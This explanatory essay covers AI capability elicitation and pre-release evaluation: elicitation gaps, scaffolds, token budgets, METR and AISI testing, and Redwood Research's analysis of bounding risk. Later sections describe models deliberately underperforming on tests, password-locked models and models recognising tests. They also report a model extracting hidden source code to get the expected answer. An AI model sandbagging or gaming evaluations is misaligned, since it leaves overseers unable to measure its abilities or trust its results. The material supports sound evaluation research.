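The order in which the results appeared doesn't show when the model acquired that ability. In late September, OpenAI had reported a slightly weaker bound, just under 2.258. The same weights could have produced that bound, the later bound of 9/4 and the proof that 9/4 is the limit, given more attempts or different instructions, so the progress doesn't necessarily mean that the model got better at mathematics. According to *OpenAI Claims It Has Proved the Exact Limit of Matrix Multiplication* (Faisal, 2026), the October work came from an internal model that OpenAI didn't name, so outsiders can't easily check how its training relates to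 these dates.

People can also overlook a result after a model has produced it. On the way to its main theorem, the November paper proved that the size of circuits that check whether all the items in a list are different must grow faster than the length of the list. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* that this settled a question open since the 1970s, and that nobody at OpenAI noticed until two outside mathematicians pointed it out. Their discovery changed what people knew about the paper without any change to the model or the proof.

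To find out when the model acquired the ability, researchers would first need to know whether its weights changed while it worked on the problem. If the weights stayed fixed, the model already had the ability when it started, at least with the tools and number of attempts that OpenAI used. If the model trained on its own partial results, as AlphaZero trains on its own games, it may have acquired part of the ability during the project.

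They would also need earlier versions of the model, including the base model and checkpoints from reinforcement learning, and would have to give each version the same tools, instructions and amount of computation. If the base model also found such proofs after many attempts, later training probably made an existing ability more reliable. If the base model failed even after a very large number of attempts and only later checkpoints succeeded, that would be good evidence that the later training created the ability. OpenAI would also have to report failed attempts, since finding a proof once in a million tries is very different from finding it on the first, and disclose any hints from people.

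One theorem is not enough for this comparison, since a checkpoint could succeed or fail on it by luck. Researchers would need a set of similarly difficult problems whose solutions none of the versions had seen. The matrix proofs could still help in testing models trained before the proofs were published. Researchers could give an earlier checkpoint the first part of a proof and measure how often it completes the rest, as in Qu's protocol, to see which steps it could already do. Newer models may have been trained on the proofs, so their success would be much weaker evidence that they could have found them.

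## Testing models before release: how much an evaluation can miss

A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release needs an upper estimate of its abilities, regardless of when it acquired them. A low test score can't provide that estimate, because it shows only that the model can do at least that well with one prompt, one set of tools and one budget, and someone else may get better results from the same weights.

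The elicitation gap is the difference between what an evaluation measured and what the same model can do with better elicitation. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) cites an example from Pimpale and colleagues, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with much more, a gap of about 29 points. The higher score is a lower bound on what the model can do, because another setup might have scored higher.

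In early guidance on this problem, METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, points out that thieves, employees or (if the weights are public) anyone could fine-tune a model after its evaluation. Even if the weights stay secure, a popular model will have many users trying different prompts and tools. A developer could also train a model to fail particular tests while it keeps most of the underlying ability, but this is harder to hide if evaluators actively try to bring the ability out.

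### Converting improvements into training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to estimate how much such improvements had already added. Ten points on a mathematics test and ten points on a reading test aren't comparable, so they converted both into training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. Suppose a model trained with compute C reaches a higher score once it has a calculator, and a model without one would need compute C′ to reach the same score. Then

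compute-equivalent gain = C′/C

In one case, a GPT-3 model with 6 billion weights wrote 100 solutions to each GSM8K problem, and a verifier (a copy trained to recognise correct solutions) chose one. This beat a fine-tuned GPT-3 model with 175 billion weights and no verifier. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so generating many solutions and choosing one with a verifier improved performance more than that increase in training compute did.

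| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of running, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | over 26 on a language benchmark | none | 5 to 50 times |
| Chain of thought | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 times |
| Calculator, search engine and other tools | over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | about 0.1% | the same |
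| Verifier choosing among 100 solutions | over 26 on GSM8K | about 0.05% | 200 times |
| Agent that searches over possible actions | over 10 on programming | none | about 80 times |

These improvements were cheap compared with training a new model, so many more people could make them. The individual figures are rough, though, because Davidson and colleagues took them from published papers, and researchers tend to choose benchmarks on which their method does well. If larger models barely improve on a benchmark, even a modest gain converts into an enormous amount of compute, and one extrapolation gave a figure of 1,200,000. The measure is also undefined when no model could do the task without the tool, because C′ doesn't exist, so it can't be applied to many of the scaffolds that turn a model into an agent.

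### Early measurements on GPT-4

METR (2024) measured gains directly on 195 tasks, such as programming, repairing servers and answering questions using the web. With a simple scaffold, the GPT-4 base model succeeded on 5% of them. The version that OpenAI had fine-tuned and updated by June 2023 succeeded on 30%, an improvement about as large as switching from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold. METR then added better tools and prompts, and a second model that picked the best of eight possible actions at each step. These additions raised the score from 30% to 38%, an increase small enough to be due to chance.

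METR took this as tentative evidence that elicitation adds little once a developer has competently trained a model to act as an agent. But the researchers spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, which probably made OpenAI's training look more effective than it was. They could also fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's limited public service, so they might have gained more than 8 points with fuller access. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 29-point gap shows that elicitation can add much more to a model that has already had this kind of training.

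METR's guidance recommends sorting an agent's failures by how easily someone could fix them. If the agent refuses on ethical grounds, or a bug cuts off its instructions, the failure is spurious, and evaluators should fix it or count the attempt as a success. If the agent misunderstands a difficult technical idea, evaluators should try to fix this on a set of practice tasks but accept any such failures that remain in the final test. Fixing other failures involves trade-offs. For instance, an agent that checks every step may run out of tokens, but telling it to check less could hurt it on other tasks.

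At the end, the evaluators state that they know of no easy way to improve the results dramatically. METR suggested having another team test this claim afterwards by trying to improve the results, and checking the whole procedure on a password-locked model. It called these recommendations informed guesses because nobody had yet run a full evaluation this way.

### Larger token budgets

METR gave its GPT-4 agents 500,000 tokens per task, and their scores had stopped rising by then. Newer models can make use of far more. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). These are the average gains when they raised the budget above its usual level:

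| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
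| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems and varied a lot between models. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose little, partly because its usual budget is already large, but HealthBench scores barely rose even with a budget more than 600 times the usual one.

Some of the improvement arises the same way as in pass@k, because the models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and an attempt counted as a success if any answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25 points when the software reported whether each answer was correct and 9 points when it didn't. A user who can't recognise the correct answer would gain less than either figure suggests.

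In cybersecurity, this objection matters less because a program can usually confirm that an attack worked. AISI measures a model's time horizon, which here means the time a skilled person needs for tasks the model completes 80% of the time. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, one recent model's horizon was about 40 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and about 4 hours with 50 million. Newer models gain more from extra tokens, so the budget also affects how fast the field seems to be moving. For models from the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at the higher budget.

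A single run with a larger token budget is affordable. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens, and a run at that limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Testing becomes expensive when evaluators run many tasks many times. For one series of tests, AISI still stops at 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare results over time, and it acknowledges that this understates what models can do. If a model's score is still rising when the tokens run out, the score is only a lower bound on the model's ability.

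### Whether a scaffold reveals an ability or adds one

Starace compared three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of research tasks for AI assistants. One let the model alternate between thinking and acting, another had it write a full plan first, and the third split the work between a planner, an actor and a reviewer. On the harder tasks, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 28 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 6 for GPT-5.5.

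The 28-point gap excludes runs that a software fault affected. If those runs count as failures, the gap is 14 points. The simplest scaffold also had somewhat different tools, so its structure may not explain the whole difference. Starace had expected stronger models to depend less on the scaffold, but among the Anthropic models the strongest gained the most on these tasks.

A more elaborate scaffold doesn't always help. METR (2026) compared its default scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the coding tools that Anthropic and OpenAI build for their own models. Neither tool gave a longer time horizon, at least for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

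A scaffold that only makes a model plan before it acts contains no information about the task, so any improvement must come from abilities the model already had. Other scaffolds clearly add abilities. Davidson and colleagues describe a system that connected GPT-4 to laboratory equipment and could synthesise several substances. GPT-4 could already write a procedure and the code to control a robot, but no prompt would have let it mix chemicals. A web browser is an intermediate case because it supplies facts the model lacks, but the model still has to choose what to search for and use what it finds.

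Testing a weaker model in the same scaffold helps separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's. GPT-3.5 did much worse than GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold, so the scaffold alone can't explain GPT-4's results.

The combined system usually matters most in a risk assessment, because a dangerous chemical is just as dangerous when a robot helped make it. But whether an ability comes from the model or the robot still affects what a developer can do about it. A company can refuse to connect its service to laboratory robots, but it can't remove an ability from weights that other people have already copied.

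### A cryptographic attack that cost $100,000

Some abilities may appear only at budgets far above those of ordinary evaluations. HAWK is a scheme for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. It was designed to withstand quantum computers, was a candidate for a US standard, and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview then found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. For the smallest version, the expected work to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸. The project took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000, roughly 10,000 times the average cost of one of AISI's runs.

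Several copies of the model worked together, with mathematical software and access to published research. The researcher supervising them wasn't an expert in this kind of cryptography and mostly advised on organising the work. Earlier research had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's mathematics could use it in an attack. One copy of the model considered the key idea and rejected it as infeasible, while another worked out how to use it. A test that ended after the first copy's attempt would have recorded a failure. But one success doesn't show how often such a project would succeed, or whether a cheaper one could have.

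In a second project, on a weakened version of the encryption standard AES, money alone was not enough. At first Claude wouldn't seriously try, and reported that there was "nothing easy to find". A researcher replied that models tend to think the problem is impossible and need a lot of prompting. Claude then rewrote its own scaffold to look for new ideas. After a few more encouraging messages and about a billion tokens of output, it found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. The messages contained no cryptography but, like "Let's think step by step", they changed what the model attempted. An evaluator who had accepted its first answer would have mistaken a low propensity to try for a lack of ability.

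Evaluators testing for such abilities also have to be able to tell when a model has succeeded. Anthropic's researchers could check the HAWK attack by running it against a real key, but two of them needed nearly a month to become confident that the AES result was correct.

### What outside evaluators could test in 2026

Before the release of Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping for a quick upper estimate of its abilities. The model solved some that no public model had solved, and METR concluded that it couldn't set an upper limit without harder tasks. METR still judged, partly from past trends and information from Anthropic, that the model was unlikely to be able to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

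To assess Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR supplemented this with its own tests, for which it had ten working days of access to the model with its reasoning visible. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, which appeared in the model's system card, the report a developer publishes about a new model.

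OpenAI gave METR the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, its unedited chain of thought, a guide to OpenAI's own scaffold, and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards (METR, 2026). The list doesn't include access to fine-tuning, which Hofstätter and colleagues recommend. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Counting such attempts as failures may hide real ability, but counting them as successes would credit the model with solving problems it had avoided.

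In a November 2026 METR report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### From elicitation to a limit on risk

If evaluators have tried hard and the model still fails, a developer may want to conclude that the risk is low. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* sets out what this conclusion requires. The developer has to:

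1. choose a measure of harm, such as how many security holes a model secretly inserts into a company's code each month
2. build a test task that resembles the real one
3. bring out the best performance the model could show on that task in real use
4. estimate from the result how much harm the model could do after release.

One source of harm is people who misuse the model. To estimate this risk, a red team plays the attackers and tries to get dangerous results from the model. The estimate holds if the team is at least as capable as the attackers it represents. A hundred full-time contractors may well be more capable than terrorists who act alone, but a team with $10 per attempt is a poor substitute for an attacker with $100,000. No team can represent everyone who will ever modify a model with public weights, using methods nobody has invented yet. If the weights stay on the developer's servers,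 the developer can repeat the tests as methods improve.

Harm could also come from the model's own behaviour, if the model performs worse in the test than it would after release, perhaps deliberately. Developers can prompt a helpful-only model, a version trained to follow even harmful requests. That training should remove a general reluctance to help, because it would show up in many of the training tasks. But it might not stop the model from deliberately underperforming on only a few important tests. Redwood Research thought the models of the time were unlikely to do this reliably, but developers have to reassess this for each more capable model.

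The alternative is to fine-tune the model on the dangerous task itself. This works if the model also underperforms on the training examples, if the training penalises it for doing so, and if the penalty then removes the habit. All three assumptions can fail:

- A developer might have only ten dangerous tasks, five for training and five for testing. If the model underperforms only when asked to collude with another model, and that task is among the five for testing, the training never touches the problem.
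- People may be unable to demonstrate or recognise the model's best work. AI agents on one research benchmark checked their scores about eight times as often as human participants did, so training them to imitate people could make them worse.
- In reinforcement learning, a model could avoid ever trying its best strategy, so that training never rewards it.

Redwood Research also argues that because "don't underperform" is a simple rule, a few examples may be enough to teach it, as Greenblatt and colleagues found with most of their password-locked models. But in such experiments, researchers can hide and recover only abilities they already know how to bring out, so the results can't show how often elicitation misses an ability that nobody has seen.

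A model can selectively underperform on tests only if it notices that it is being tested. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes seems to notice, based on Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' readings of its activations. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily hold back, but evaluators can no longer assume that it behaves the same way in tests and in ordinary use.

Evaluators can also mistake the effect of a safeguard for inability. An open refusal is easy to spot in a transcript, but a safeguard that makes answers vaguer or less accurate without notice produces only a poor answer, much like those from password-locked models. Evaluators can avoid this problem by testing a version without safeguards, as METR could with GPT-5.6 Sol, provided that the developer has removed all of them.

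### How large a safety margin

Since no procedure finds every capability, Davidson and colleagues recommend leaving a safety margin by taking precautions before a model's measured ability reaches the dangerous level. They cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, under which a model passed a task by succeeding in 10% of attempts and met the threshold by passing half of the tasks.

Past elicitation gaps give a rough idea of how large a safety margin should be. If 60% on some test would be dangerous and better elicitation has previously added up to 30 points, precautions should start at 30%. Under that rule, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 33% would have triggered precautions, and its 62.2% with better elicitation shows that they would have been justified. But a margin set this way is reliable only if future gains resemble past ones.

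Evaluators can also extrapolate from smaller budgets. AISI found that success on its cybersecurity tasks rises by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubles. In its example, a model might score 5% with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is a gain of about 5.4 points for each of 4.6 doublings, so 100 million tokens should give about 35%. Going from a $10 run to a $100,000 project takes more than 13 further doublings, which would put the same line above 100%. The curve has to flatten before then, but evaluators can't tell where from the cheap runs alone.
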